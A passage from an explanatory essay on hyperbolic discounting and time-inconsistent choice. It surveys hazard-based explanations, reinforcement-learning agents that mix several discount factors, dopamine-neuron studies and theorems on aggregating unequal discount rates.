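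V × [∫₀^T q e^(−rt) dt + (1 − qT) e^(−rT)]

The first term covers fruit that ripens early and the second covers fruit that ripens on its due date.

With r = 0.5 and q = 0.1 per day, the blackberries are worth 3.37 at the start and the raspberries 2.54, so the bird chooses the blackberries. If neither fruit ripens early and no crows come, then on day 4 the raspberries are ripe and worth 10, while the blackberries are worth 9.55. If the bird can still change bushes, it should now prefer the raspberries. The values cross about half a day before day 4.

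Without the possibility of early ripening, the bird would have preferred the raspberries all along. The blackberries start with a 50% chance of ripening early, which falls to 17% after four days without ripening. The raspberries lose their chance of ripening early too, but this matters less because they are worth less and were due sooner.

An observer who knows only the sizes and due dates of the rewards would see this as giving in to temptation. By the definition used here it is not self-conflict, because the bird has learned something. At the start, it would already have preferred the raspberries if both bushes were still unripe on day 4. Like the agent that changed its plan after hearing of a bankruptcy, the bird is responding to news, although its news is only that nothing has happened. Dasgupta and Maskin note that an agent like this would not want to commit itself to a choice in advance.

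They then explain how real conflict could develop. Suppose animals can judge a reward's size and usual time of arrival, but not the odds that it will come early. Natural selection would give them urges suited to the average odds. In a laboratory where food never comes early, waiting provides no information, so the best policy is to choose one option and keep to it. The animal still has the urge to switch, and this time the urge puts it in conflict with itself.

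An animal that faces the same choice many times might then learn to block the switch. Dasgupta and Maskin argue that the pigeon experiments fit this account. In early rounds, few birds pecked the key that prevented switching, and most of those that came to use it regularly had often switched to the smaller reward. It is still unclear why birds did not evolve the ability to turn off the urge to switch once experience had shown it to be harmful. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that this may be too difficult physiologically, or that learning to commit works well enough.

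The result also depends on how arrival times vary. If only the nearer reward could come early during some period, waiting through that period without receiving it would make it less attractive. Dasgupta and Maskin think their assumptions hold in a wide range of cases, but accept that a proper test would have to examine the decisions a species typically faces.

### Does danger explain real impatience?

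Some evidence connects patience with trust. Halevy cites a 1956 study by Alvin Mahrer in which children chose delayed rewards more often once they had more trust in the person making the promise. Cavatorta and Groom (2019) show that exponential discounters who doubt a payment can look hyperbolic in an experiment, typically more so if they are more tolerant of risk. For people, a broken promise is also a more plausible danger than death over a few weeks. Tannira and Bettencourt report that the discount rates predicted from mortality alone are 10 to 100 times smaller than those observed in humans and animals.

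Human mortality also rises with age after about 14, whereas a hyperbolic curve requires the expected hazard to fall. Halevy replies that people do not know how frail they are, and that each year they survive may lower their estimate of their own frailty faster than ageing raises the risk. With an exponential prior over frailty, the expected hazard falls only if the annual hazard a person expects at the start is greater than the rate at which mortality grows with age. Tannira and Bettencourt use a growth rate of 9% a year in an example about retirement. At that rate, the person would have to start out expecting a risk of death of about 9% a year, but life tables put the actual risk at age 65 between roughly 1% and 1.6%.

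Sozou's account assumes that the perceived chance of getting a reward falls hyperbolically with delay, and that the reward's value is its size times that chance. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* states these two assumptions separately. Researchers could test the account by asking people how likely they think each payment is. Someone who is certain of being paid and still discounts steeply must have another reason.

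Epper and Fehr-Duda's *Risk in Time* shows that a known, constant risk can produce falling discount rates if people do not weight probabilities in proportion to their size. If a person applies the same weighting afresh each day, Strotz's theorem implies that their plans will be inconsistent. *An anticipated surprise-hazard framework for risky intertemporal choices* (2025) also starts with a hazard that produces exponential discounting by itself, then adds anticipated surprise to obtain a nearly hyperbolic curve and inconsistent choices. Uncertainty about payment is therefore not enough to predict the shape of the curve or whether the agent will keep to its plans.

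Pigeons are the hardest case for the learning account. If k is estimated at 3 per second, the account implies that a bird initially expects a hazard of 3 per second, with promised food typically vanishing in well under a second. If the food then arrived after ten seconds in each of 1,000 trials, the bird should lower its hazard estimate to about 0.0001 per second and become almost perfectly patient. But pigeons still choose impulsively after hundreds of trials.

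In the gamma family, a prior that changes more slowly with experience does not solve this, because the uncertainty that makes the discount curve hyperbolic also makes the agent learn quickly. *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, a study of animals exploring an unfamiliar object, gives timid animals such a prior: their estimate of the danger from predators barely changes after ten safe visits, while that of brave animals quickly approaches zero. But a gamma prior that hardly changes after 1,000 safe trials must have a very large n, and its discount curve is then almost exponential.

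Halevy suggests that people may instead bring to experiments a hard-wired rule suited to a world where promises often fail. That could explain where a hyperbolic curve came from. But an animal or person that applies the same curve afresh each time, whatever the evidence, behaves like the restarting agent, not Sozou's learner.

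## Learning agents that combine several discount rates

Temporal-difference learning corrects each stored value by a fraction of the prediction error. *Don't Let Me Do That!*, a review of models of precommitment, defines this error as the reward received plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the stored value of the old one. Hyperbolic weights break the recursion this method relies on, so it does not directly produce an agent that restarts a hyperbolic discount curve at every choice.

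One possible repair is to apply the hyperbolic formula to each transition between states. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, tested this in a simulation. When the program waited ten time steps in one state before a reward, it applied the formula once and discounted hyperbolically. When the same wait was split into ten one-step states, it applied the one-step discount ten times. With k = 1, the reward keeps 1/11 of its value in the first case and 1/1024 in the second, which is exponential discounting with γ = 1/2. The discount curve therefore depended on how the program divided time into states.

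### A hyperbola made of exponentials

A better solution starts from an integral. If t is the delay in steps, then

∫₀¹ γ^t dγ = 1/(1+t)

The average of γ^t over all discount factors between 0 and 1 is 1/(1 + t), which is the hyperbolic weight for k = 1. This average is 1/2 at a delay of one step and 1/3 at two steps. It falls sharply over the first few steps because γ^t shrinks quickly for discount factors near 0. The curve then flattens because almost all of the remaining average comes from high discount factors, for which γ^t shrinks slowly.

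Other values of k require a weighted average:

1/(1+kt) = ∫₀¹ w(γ) γ^t dγ, with w(γ) = (1/k) γ^(1/k − 1)

When the hyperbolic discounting parameter k is below 1, the weights favour discount factors near 1. The weighted integral over discount factors γ is Sozou's integral over hazard rates λ, rewritten with γ = e^(−λ).

Fedus and colleagues extend the result from single rewards to value functions. The hyperbolic value of an action is the sum of the expected rewards that follow it, each multiplied by 1/(1+kt). Replacing that weight with the integral and changing the order of the sum and the integral gives

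V_hyperbolic = ∫₀¹ w(γ) V_γ dγ

where V_γ is the ordinary exponential value with discount factor γ. Each V_γ has its own recursion, so a program can learn it in the usual way. The program then combines the finished values, and never has to pass a hyperbolic value from one state to the next. The exchange of sum and integral requires finite totals, so Fedus and colleagues restrict the method to tasks that end.

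The same construction works for any discount function that is a weighted average of exponentials. The beta-delta formula, for example, needs only two learners, one with γ = 0, which counts only immediate rewards, and one with γ = δ. Weighting the first by 1 − β and the second by β multiplies an immediate reward by 1 and a reward t steps later by β × δ^t.

### From many small learners to one network

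Kurth-Nelson and Redish built their agent from a population of small learners, which they called µAgents. Each had its own discount factor, drawn at random between 0 and 1, along with its own value function and prediction error. The whole agent averaged the learners' values for each option and chose options with higher averages more often.

The simulated agent was tested with a procedure that Mazur had designed for animals. It chose between two levers with different rewards, and the delay to one reward was adjusted until it chose both levers equally often. The extra delay that cancels out the advantage of the larger reward is constant for an exponential discounter, but for a hyperbolic discounter it grows as the smaller reward moves further away. With k = 1, a hyperbolic discounter values 10 units now the same as 15 units in half a step, and 10 units in four steps the same as 15 units in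 six and a half steps. The agent followed the hyperbolic pattern, although every learner inside it discounted exponentially.

Each learner needed its own value function for the agent to discount hyperbolically over a chain of states. When Kurth-Nelson and Redish made the learners share one value function, the agent still discounted hyperbolically over a single long state, but it discounted exponentially over a chain of short ones. A shared value function averages the learners' discounting after every step, so each step multiplies the value by the average γ of 1/2. With separate value functions, each learner applies its own γ along the whole chain, and the agent averages only at the end.

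A few dozen learners, rather than an infinite number, were enough to approximate a hyperbola closely, and the main results held with ten, though with more noise. Populations with more impatient learners discounted faster overall, and a population made up mostly of very patient and very impatient learners did not produce a hyperbola. Kurth-Nelson and Redish suggest that large data sets could show whether people's discount curves are true hyperbolas or sums of exponentials. Researchers had already made that comparison for forgetting, which a sum of exponentials describes better.

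Ten years later, Fedus and colleagues adapted the idea to deep learning. Their agent works as follows:

1. Choose k, the number of discount factors and the highest one that still trains stably. Set most of the discount factors close to 1.
2. Train one neural network to represent the current state, with a small output layer for each discount factor. Each layer estimates the exponential value of every available action.
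3. Multiply each estimate by w(γ) and by the gap to the next discount factor, then add the results. This approximates the integral with a row of rectangles.
4. Take the action with the highest total.

Because the output layers share the rest of the network, each additional discount factor adds little computation. But leaving out the discount factors nearest 1 distorts the curve at long delays. With k = 1 and no discount factor above 0.99, even an exact integral would give a reward 100 steps away a weight of about 0.0036 instead of 0.0099. At long enough delays, any such agent discounts almost exponentially, at the rate set by its largest discount factor.

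### Pathworld and Atari

Fedus and colleagues first tested the method in Pathworld, an environment where the agent chooses one of several paths and follows it to the end. The first path takes one step and pays 1 unit, the second takes four steps and pays 2, the third takes nine steps and pays 3, and so on. The agent trained without hazards to maximise hyperbolically discounted reward. In the test, each episode had an unknown hazard rate, so the agent could die before reaching the reward. These rates came from the exponential distribution that corresponds to a hyperbolic curve with k = 0.05.

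The hyperbolic agent estimated the paths' true values with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for agents with a single discount factor. An agent with γ = 0.975 also picked the best path, despite misjudging the paths' values. It would value a 16-step path at 2.67 instead of 2.22, and a 100-step path at 0.80 instead of 1.67. Those errors would matter if the best path were closed, or if the agent had to decide how much reward to give up for access to it.

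The hyperbolic agent's advantage also depended on knowing the hazards. Its error rose to 0.493 when k was set at twice its true value. The error was 0.814 with k at half its true value and 1.281 with k at four times its true value, both worse than the error of the best single discount factor. When hazards came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the hyperbolic agent's error was 0.235, compared with 0.266 for γ = 0.975.

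Pathworld can't reveal a preference reversal, because the agent chooses a path once and can't reconsider. The experiment shows that a program can calculate hyperbolic values, but not what it would do if it had to choose again along the way.

Fedus and colleagues then tested the hyperbolic method on Atari video games, which involve thousands of decisions. They added it to Rainbow, a strong baseline in 2019 that combined several improvements to Q-learning. Q-learning estimates the value of taking an action now and the best available actions afterwards. The hyperbolic version scored higher than Rainbow on 14 of 19 randomly chosen games, with three training runs per game.

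Unlike Rainbow, the hyperbolic agent learned values for many discount factors and used their weighted sum to choose its actions. To separate the effects of these two changes, the researchers trained a third agent that learned all the values but acted on only one of them, as Rainbow does. It performed about as well as the hyperbolic agent. The improvement therefore seems to have come from learning over several horizons, which may give the shared network more to learn from each experience, rather than from choosing actions by hyperbolic discounting.

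Extra horizons improved a simpler agent called C51 on nine of ten games. But they worked badly with prioritised replay, which trains the agent on some past experiences more often than others, and this combination lowered scores on four of the ten games. The researchers had ranked the experiences by their average prediction error across all horizons. Early results were better when they used only the error for the highest discount factor.

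The third agent also shows that a program can learn values at several discount rates and still choose consistently. If it acts on only one exponentially discounted value, the others can influence what it learns without ever changing how it ranks two rewards with fixed dates. Its choices can conflict over time when it acts on a combination of the values.

### Two steady learners and an unsteady average

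The smallest example has two learners, one with γ = 0.2 and one with γ = 0.9. The agent weights them equally and faces the usual choice between 10 units and 15 units one step later. The table compares the values of the two rewards.

| Valuation | Smaller reward is immediate | One step away | Four steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.2 alone | 10 against 3 | 2 against 0.6 | 0.016 against 0.005 |
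| γ = 0.9 alone | 10 against 13.5 | 9 against 12.15 | 6.56 against 8.86 |
| Average of the two | 10 against 8.25 | 5.5 against 6.38 | 3.29 against 4.43 |

The impatient learner always prefers the 10 units, and the patient one always prefers the 15. The agent, which averages their values, prefers the 15 units when the 10 are four steps or one step away, but takes the 10 when they are immediate. Its preference reverses even though neither the learners' rankings nor their weights have changed.

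Each learner's contribution to the total changes as the rewards get closer. From four steps away, the impatient learner values both rewards at almost nothing, so its preference for the 10 units has hardly any effect. When the 10 units are immediate, both learners value them in full. The impatient learner then values the smaller reward 7 units above the larger one, which outweighs the patient learner's 3.5-unit preference for the larger reward.

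The same thing happens with any fixed mixture of different discount factors. As rewards get further away, the patient learners account for a larger share of the remaining value, so the fraction of value left after one more step of delay rises. In this example, it rises from 0.55 for an immediate reward towards 0.9 for distant ones. The agent can reverse its preference whenever the smaller reward is between 55% and 90% of the larger one, as it is here (10 is 67% of 15). By Strotz's theorem, a fixed mixture avoids this only if all the learners have the same γ.

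Whether the agent's preferences reverse also depends on how it combines its learners. If each learner cast one equal vote for whichever of two dated rewards it preferred, the result would be the same at any distance, because an exponential learner never changes its vote. Averaging the learners' values also takes into account how strongly each prefers its choice, and that strength changes with distance. Voting has other difficulties when there are more than two options. Silviu Pitis has proved an impossibility theorem about merging agents with unequal discount rates.

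A learning program must also estimate what it will do later. The formula of Fedus and colleagues requires every V_γ to describe the same policy. If the program instead trains each value function by ordinary Q-learning, the impatient one is calculated as if the agent will take the 10 units, and the patient one as if it will wait for the 15. Four steps before the choice, the average of their values is 4.44, but the agent will take the 10 units, which are worth only 3.29 to it at that distance. The agent is naive in the technical sense, and more training of the same kind would not correct the mistake.

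A related method called SARSA avoids this error by learning the value of the policy that the agent actually follows. Both learners' estimates are then based on the agent taking the 10 units, and the average of these estimates is 3.29. This makes the forecast accurate but does not by itself change the choice.

### Dopamine neurons with different discount rates

Animals may also learn with several discount rates. Many neuroscientists believe that dopamine neurons in the midbrain signal prediction errors, because these neurons fire more when rewards are better than expected. In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) investigated whether different dopamine neurons use different discount factors.

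Researchers trained eight mice to associate four smells with water that arrived after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. On average, neurons responded most strongly to the smell paired with the shortest delay, but individual neurons differed widely. Some responded strongly only to that smell, while the responses of others declined gradually as the delay grew.

Exponential curves fitted the 50 neurons in the analysis better than hyperbolic ones. The average discount factor was 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. A neuron one standard deviation above the average would respond to water 3.75 seconds away as if the water had kept about 38% of its value, compared with 2% for a neuron one standard deviation below.

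An earlier experiment suggested that single dopamine neurons discount hyperbolically. Masset and colleagues think the result was biased because the experiment used unannounced rewards to measure the response at zero delay. Surprise makes those responses especially large, which exaggerates the initial drop in value.

In a second task, mice watched a virtual corridor move past until they received water at the end. As the reward approached, some neurons became more active and others less active. Different discount factors can explain both patterns. Value rises as the reward gets closer, but the prediction error is positive only if that rise is greater than the loss from discounting. Activity should therefore increase in neurons with a high discount factor and decrease in those with a low one. Across the 43 neurons recorded in both tasks, the discount factors estimated from the two tasks had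 a correlation of 0.45, which suggests that the discount factor is partly a stable property of the neuron.

A population like this could generate a hyperbolic curve in the way Kurth-Nelson and Redish proposed, but the recordings do not show that it does. The researchers used the mice's licking before a reward to measure how the animals discounted delay, and found no correlation between the licking and the neurons' discount factors. They also could not tell whether the neurons contribute to separate value functions or a shared one, because both models explained the activity in the corridor. This matters because the simulated agent with a shared value function discounted exponentially over a chain of states.

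Several discount rates can be useful even if an animal never averages them. Suppose a learner with γ = 0.5 gives a cue a value of 1. The cue could mean 1 unit now or 8 units in three steps. A second learner with γ = 0.9 would value the immediate reward at 1 and the delayed one at 5.8. Comparing the two learners' values therefore reveals the reward's size and delay. In simulations by Masset and colleagues, a separate network used this information to predict when a reward would arrive, or to calculate its hyperbolic value.

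The 2023 version of the work included a maze in which a long horizon was best at the first junction and a short one was best at the second, where random rewards further ahead were a distraction. Masset and colleagues found that, after limited experience, an agent with one discount factor made the best choice 83% of the time, and an agent with two did so 94% of the time.

Other recordings support the idea of several time horizons. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* (2024) reports that dopamine signals in three regions of the rat striatum, a brain area that receives dopamine, reflect different horizons, with the fastest signals in the dorsolateral region and the slowest in the ventral one. In *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025) propose that the population of dopamine neurons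 represents the probabilities of different combinations of reward size and delay, whereas standard temporal-difference learning keeps only an average.

*Many Possible Futures* (2025), the Champalimaud Foundation's own account of that study, adds that when rewards usually came late, the neurons became more sensitive to distant rewards, while each kept its place relative to the others. The population's activity also predicted how the mice behaved while they waited for a reward, a link that Masset and colleagues did not find for the discount factors of individual neurons. Margarida Sousa suggests that mice might weight the same information differently depending on hunger, so that a hungry mouse favours a small, quick reward and a sated one a larger, later reward.

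### An agent that adjusts its own horizon

Masset later worked with Manoosh Samiei and Doina Precup on a program that learns such weights. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* starts from the observation that the best discount factor depends on the task. In a grid world with 40 rewards, the best discount factor was about 0.94 when the rewards lay close together and about 0.97 when they were more spread out. Higher discount factors also worked better when there were fewer rewards.

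The program keeps a separate table of values, or critic, for each discount factor and trains it with a form of SARSA. A small network called a gate uses the current state to assign the critics weights that add up to 1. The program usually takes the action with the highest weighted value, but sometimes explores at random.

The gate learns from the mixture's prediction error, calculated without discounting. If the mixture valued an action too low, the gate gives more weight to critics that valued it higher, and vice versa. The designers therefore do not have to choose one γ for the task, although they still choose the range of candidates.

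They tested the program on three tasks in sequence, each lasting 4,000 episodes and worth at most 40 points. In the first, it collected 40 scattered rewards. In the second, it had to reach a goal worth 40 points while avoiding lava. In the third, it could collect eight rewards worth half a point each and a 36-point jackpot that disappeared after a time limit. The best single agents had effective horizons of 16 to 32 steps on the first task, 32 to 512 steps on the second and 128 steps on the third.

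In ten training runs that differed only in their random numbers, the mixture scored 36 to 40 points, about as much as the best agents with one discount factor. In the third task, it learned to reach the jackpot in every run but was less reliable at collecting the small rewards. The gate's weights varied more than the scores. In the third task, the gate settled on a suitable discount factor in four runs and favoured less suitable ones in five others. The mixture sometimes reached the jackpot with a discount factor that failed when an agent used it alone.

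Each time the task changed, the researchers helped the program adapt by restoring its tendency to explore and resetting its learning rate to a value they had chosen for the new task. They did not compare the program with other methods of adjusting γ, and the grids were small enough for it to use tables of values instead of neural networks.

They also offer a theorem stating conditions under which the gate will find the best horizon. These include that every critic has learned its values correctly and that the critic with the best horizon has the smallest undiscounted prediction error. If the set includes γ = 1, both conditions can hold only when 1 is the best choice, because a fully trained critic with γ = 1 has no such error on average. Yet in the second and third tasks, agents with γ = 1 were not among the best. The gate's success with shorter horizons must therefore depend on something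 outside the theorem, perhaps the fact that values for distant rewards are harder to learn.

### Whether changing the weights prevents a reversal

Changing the weights in the right way can prevent the reversal that fixed weights caused in the two-learner example. Suppose the agent plans four steps before the smaller reward, with equal weights on the learners with γ = 0.2 and γ = 0.9. At each step, it multiplies each learner's weight by that learner's γ, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

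| Steps since the plan | Weight on γ = 0.2 | Weight on γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 18% | 82% |
| 2 | 5% | 95% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 99.8% |

When the smaller reward becomes immediate, the agent values the 15 units at about 13.5 and waits as planned. It now gives each learner the same weight as when it made the plan, apart from a common scale factor. Lattimore and Hutter's condition requires this rescaling, which matches how Sozou's agent lowers its estimate of the hazard as it survives.

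This rule depends on how long ago the agent made its plan. If a state records only the agent's position, a gate cannot apply the rule in general, because the agent may reach the same position after different amounts of time. The gate could apply it if the state also included a clock, or if the agent always took the same amount of time to reach a given position.

Weights that depend on the state can also create a conflict. Suppose an agent chooses between 10 units now and 15 units one step later, giving a learner with γ = 0.2 a fixed weight of 30% and a learner with γ = 0.9 a weight of 70%. It values the 15 units at 10.35, so it waits, and it also prefers the 15 when both rewards are further away. Now suppose a gate raises the weight of the γ = 0.2 learner to 50% whenever a reward is within reach. The agent still plans to wait while both rewards are distant, but once the 10 units are immediate,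 it values the 15 at only 8.25 and takes the 10. A mouse that discounts more steeply when hungry could reverse its preference in the same way, even if it knew in advance that it would be hungry.

The training target in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* should generally discourage such reversals. An agent that predicted undiscounted rewards perfectly would value the two options at 10 and 15 from any distance, so it would always wait for the larger reward. With only the two critics in the example, it would get closest to the undiscounted value of waiting by giving all the weight to γ = 0.9, which would also lead it to wait.

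The gate is trained only to reduce prediction errors, and nothing in its training directly penalises a change of ranking between states. Its weights also differed from run to run. The program reached the jackpot in every run, which shows that it could put a large, distant reward ahead of small ones nearby. The researchers reported only its scores and weights, so their results don't establish whether it ever reversed a preference. Testing this would require offering it the same two rewards, each due at a fixed time, from several distances and comparing its rankings.

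## Merging unequal discount rates into one consistent preference

A fixed average of exponential learners can reverse its preferences unless they all use the same γ. Another way of combining them might give a consistent agent. Economists asked this question about households and governments before computer scientists asked it about programs. Both found that a consistent combination requires giving something up, and they have disagreed about what to give up.

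### Play today, work tomorrow

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of an agent that chooses every day between play and work. A day of play is worth 0.5 and a day of work 0.3. The agent discounts play with γ = 0.5 and work with γ = 0.9, then adds the two discounted totals.

On the first day, play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3. Valued from the first day, play on the second day is worth 0.25 and work 0.27, and work's lead is larger on the third. The best plan is therefore to play on the first day and work every day after that, which scores 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.20. Always working scores 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3.00, and always playing scores 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1.00.

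If the agent plans again on the second day, play is again worth 0.5 and work 0.3, so it plays and again intends to start work the next day. An agent that replans every day always plays, so by its first-day valuation it gets 1.00 when it could have had 3.20.

The agent is in the same situation every morning. A policy that depends only on the current situation has to treat every day alike, and the best such policy is to work every day, which yields 3.00. To get 3.20, the agent needs a policy that also depends on whether it has already taken its day of play.

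### One reward at two rates

The agent discounts play and work, which are separate sources of reward, at different rates and then adds the results into one number. Different rates cause the same inconsistency with a single source of reward, as they did for the agent with two learners. The inconsistency therefore doesn't require a conflict between two motives, although this example could be read that way.

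Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, describe a couple, Constantine and Patience, who share everything they consume and enjoy it equally. Constantine's daily discount factor is 0.5 and Patience's is 0.8, and they choose the option with the larger combined discounted value. Offered 10 units today or 15 tomorrow, they take the 10, because its combined value is 20 and that of the 15 is 19.5. If both rewards are delayed by a day, the values become 13 and 13.35, and they prefer to wait for the 15. Jackson and Yariv note that the partners could equally be two motives in one person. *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* (2016) adds the case of a single decision maker who is unsure which discount function to apply.

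*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent may need memory even when everyone it serves receives identical rewards. Alice and Bob run a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can renovate once, in any year. Each loses $1 million that year and earns $6 million every year afterwards. Alice's discount factor γ is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. The table gives the discounted totals in millions of dollars.

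| Years before renovating | Alice | Bob | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice would renovate at once and Bob never would, but their joint total is highest, at 14.11, if they wait two years and then renovate. A manager who recalculated the best joint plan each year would always decide to wait two more years, and so would never renovate. A manager with no memory could do slightly better by renovating with a one-in-four chance each year, but the expected total would be 13.67, still below that of the two-year plan.

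### Pitis's theorem

Pitis proves that no method of combining components with different discount factors can avoid this problem in general, as long as the agent's preferences depend only on its current state. The theorem uses four conditions:

- Expected utility: the agent and each of its components rank uncertain prospects by their average value, weighted by probability.
- Dynamic consistency: if two plans begin with the same step, the agent ranks them the same way before and after that step.
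- Pareto indifference: if every component is indifferent between two plans, so is the agent.
- Unrestricted domain: the method has to work for any combination of component preferences, including ones with different discount factors.

By a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, expected utility and Pareto indifference together imply that the agent's value is a weighted sum of its components' values. With two components,

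V = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂

Now take two plans that begin with the same step, and suppose that this step brings the agent back to the state it started from. Write V₁′ and V₂′ for the values that the components give to the rest of a plan once the step is over. Before the step, each component discounts the rest of the plan once, at its own rate. The reward from the shared step is the same in both plans, so the agent ranks them by

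w₁γ₁V₁′ + w₂γ₂V₂′

After the step, the agent is in the same state as before and so has the same weights. It now ranks the plans by

w₁V₁′ + w₂V₂′

Dynamic consistency requires the two formulas to agree on every pair of plans. If both components have some weight, this is possible only when γ₁ = γ₂ or when the components never disagree in a way that exposes the difference between γ₁ and γ₂. Unrestricted domain rules out assuming the second case.

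In the play-and-work example, the agent should play whenever the weight on play is more than 0.6 times the weight on work. A day in advance, the ratio of these weights is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, so the agent plans to work. On the day itself the ratio is 1, so it plays.

### Groups whose members differ in patience

Jackson and Yariv had proved a similar result for groups that choose between streams of consumption with no uncertainty, so their proof does not need expected utility. They consider any smooth collective utility function that respects unanimity, so that the group prefers one stream to another whenever all its members do. If the function is also time consistent by their definition, it must use the discount factor of one member and give no weight to anyone who discounts at a different rate.

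A compromise discount rate fails because it can reject a change that everyone in the group wants. Suppose one person has γ = 0 and cares only about today, another has γ = 1 and values all days equally, and a planner uses the average, 0.5. A change would add 1 unit today, remove 6 tomorrow and add 6 the day after. Each person counts this as a gain of 1 unit, but the planner calculates 1 − 3 + 1.5 = −0.5 and rejects the change.

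Majority voting has a different problem, which is that the group's preferences can form a cycle. Suppose a third person with γ = 0.5 joins the group, and a second proposal gives 2 extra units today, removes 6 tomorrow and adds 3 the day after. The people with γ = 0 and γ = 1 prefer the first proposal to no change. Those with γ = 0 and γ = 0.5 prefer the second proposal to the first. But those with γ = 0.5 and γ = 1 prefer no change to the second proposal.

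If the group maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities, it becomes biased towards the present, as Constantine and Patience are. If the members' discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group's discounting is exactly hyperbolic. This follows from the same integral that Fedus and colleagues used to build their agent. Companies have the same problem. In *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates* (2026), a planner who averages the shareholders' discount rates becomes inconsistent about when to pay dividends.

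Millner and Heal (2016) reply in *Collective Intertemporal Choice* that Jackson and Yariv's theorem relies on a definition of time consistency that combines stationarity with an unstated assumption of time invariance. Groups with unequal discount factors cannot have stationary preferences unless one member dictates, but they may still keep to their plans if they give up time invariance.

The objection also applies to Jackson and Yariv's laboratory experiments, in which subjects chose on behalf of groups whose members had different discount factors. Three-quarters of the subjects were biased towards the present, and fewer than 2% were classed as time consistent. But each subject chose only once between fixed streams, so the experiments tested only stationarity, as Millner and Heal point out.

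### Which condition to give up

An agent that gives up dynamic consistency keeps playing a game against its future selves forever. Dropping expected utility seems to offer little, since Jackson and Yariv find much the same conflict without assuming it. Restricting the domain to components with equal discount factors makes sense for a designer who can set every γ, but it doesn't help a couple or a company whose members already discount differently.

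In *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, Feng and Ke (2018) instead weaken the Pareto condition. They treat the people alive at each date as a separate generation and require the planner to follow a unanimous preference only if every generation shares it. In the three-day example, the impatient person's counterpart tomorrow would lose 6 units and object, so the planner may reject the proposal.

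Under this condition, a planner can discount exponentially and still give weight to everyone. If people all enjoy the same things and discount exponentially, the planner only has to be more patient than the least patient person. If their tastes differ too, and the horizon is long enough, the planner generally has to be more patient than the most patient person. Such a planner is consistent without memory. But it discounts play and work at the same rate, so it would choose the same activity every day and could never follow the plan worth 3.20.

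Pitis keeps all four conditions and gives up the assumption behind them, that the agent's preferences depend only on its current state.

### Weights that change at every step

The proof of the theorem depends on the weights returning to w₁ and w₂ after the shared step. Pitis's repair instead multiplies each component's weight by that component's discount factor at every step, the same rule that kept the two-learner agent to its plan. After one step the weights are w₁γ₁ and w₂γ₂, the weights the agent used when it judged the rest of the plan in advance.

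In the example, play and work both start with a weight of 1. On the second day the weights are 0.5 and 0.9, so play is worth 0.25 and work 0.27, and the agent works as planned. The ratio of play's weight to work's falls further every day after that, so the agent keeps working and collects the full 3.20.

The same rule lets the hotel manager carry out the two-year plan. Renovating now instead of a year later gives Alice 0.67 more and Bob 1.67 less, so the manager should wait until Alice's weight is more than 2.5 times Bob's. That ratio is 1 at the start, 2 after one year and 4 after two.

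Millner and Heal had derived this rule for groups. They proved that it is the only possible rule if the group maximises a weighted sum of its members' discounted utilities and at least two members with different discount factors always have some weight.

If the discount factors are fixed, the agent needs little extra memory because it only has to count its steps. Feinberg and Shwartz explain in *Mixed Criteria*, a survey of problems that combine several discount factors, that such a problem becomes an ordinary one once the state includes a clock. Bahmani and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that is efficient provided that no two discount factors are extremely close. It first solves the problem for the most patient person, whose preferences decide everything in the long run, with the others breaking ties. Then it works backwards through the early steps, where less patient people can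 still change which choice is best. Finding the best policy without a clock is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

### The first moment rules for ever

The larger problem is that the agent keeps acting on the preferences it had at the start. After 20 days, its weight on play is less than a hundred-thousandth of its weight on work. If a day of play were then worth 10,000 units and a day of work 0.3, the agent would still work, while an identical agent started that day would play.

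When an agent's discount factors differ, its preferences today can conflict with those it had on the first day. To stay consistent, it must always follow the first day's preferences, which Pitis recognises as a kind of dictatorship by the first period. An agent with a single exponential discount function never faces this conflict.

Whether that is reasonable depends on what the discount factors represent. In Sozou's model they represent competing hypotheses about an unknown hazard, and each day the agent survives is evidence for the hypotheses with a lower hazard, and so a higher discount factor. With play and work, the low γ on play instead represents a preference for having fun soon, and a day of playing is no evidence that this preference was mistaken.

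Millner and Heal describe a case in which it does seem right to give the starting date special weight. Ada and Bertha, identical twins, inherit a fortune, and a planner divides it equally. Ada spends quickly and Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner who applied equal weights afresh would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada, whereas a consistent planner would leave them with Bertha. Millner and Heal think most people would find the transfer unfair, because the twins' shares should reflect everything they have received since the inheritance.

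In their other case, a country discovers enough oil to last for generations. The citizens alive at each date decide how much to extract, and they disagree about how much their descendants matter. Each generation is likely to weigh its own members' opinions afresh, since earlier generations can no longer insist on the old plan. Millner and Heal are predicting how such decisions get made, not defending them.

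A single agent is like the twins in that the same individual made the plan and lives with the results. It is like the oil-owning country if its present preferences matter in their own right, so that its first-day preferences don't automatically take priority. The value of keeping to plans does not settle which comparison is better, because both the replanning agent and the consistent one act on preferences the agent had at some point.

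### Forgetting old preferences gradually

Pitis proposes a compromise called historical discounting, in which the agent still counts its earlier preferences but gives them less weight as they get older. A parameter η controls how quickly that weight falls.

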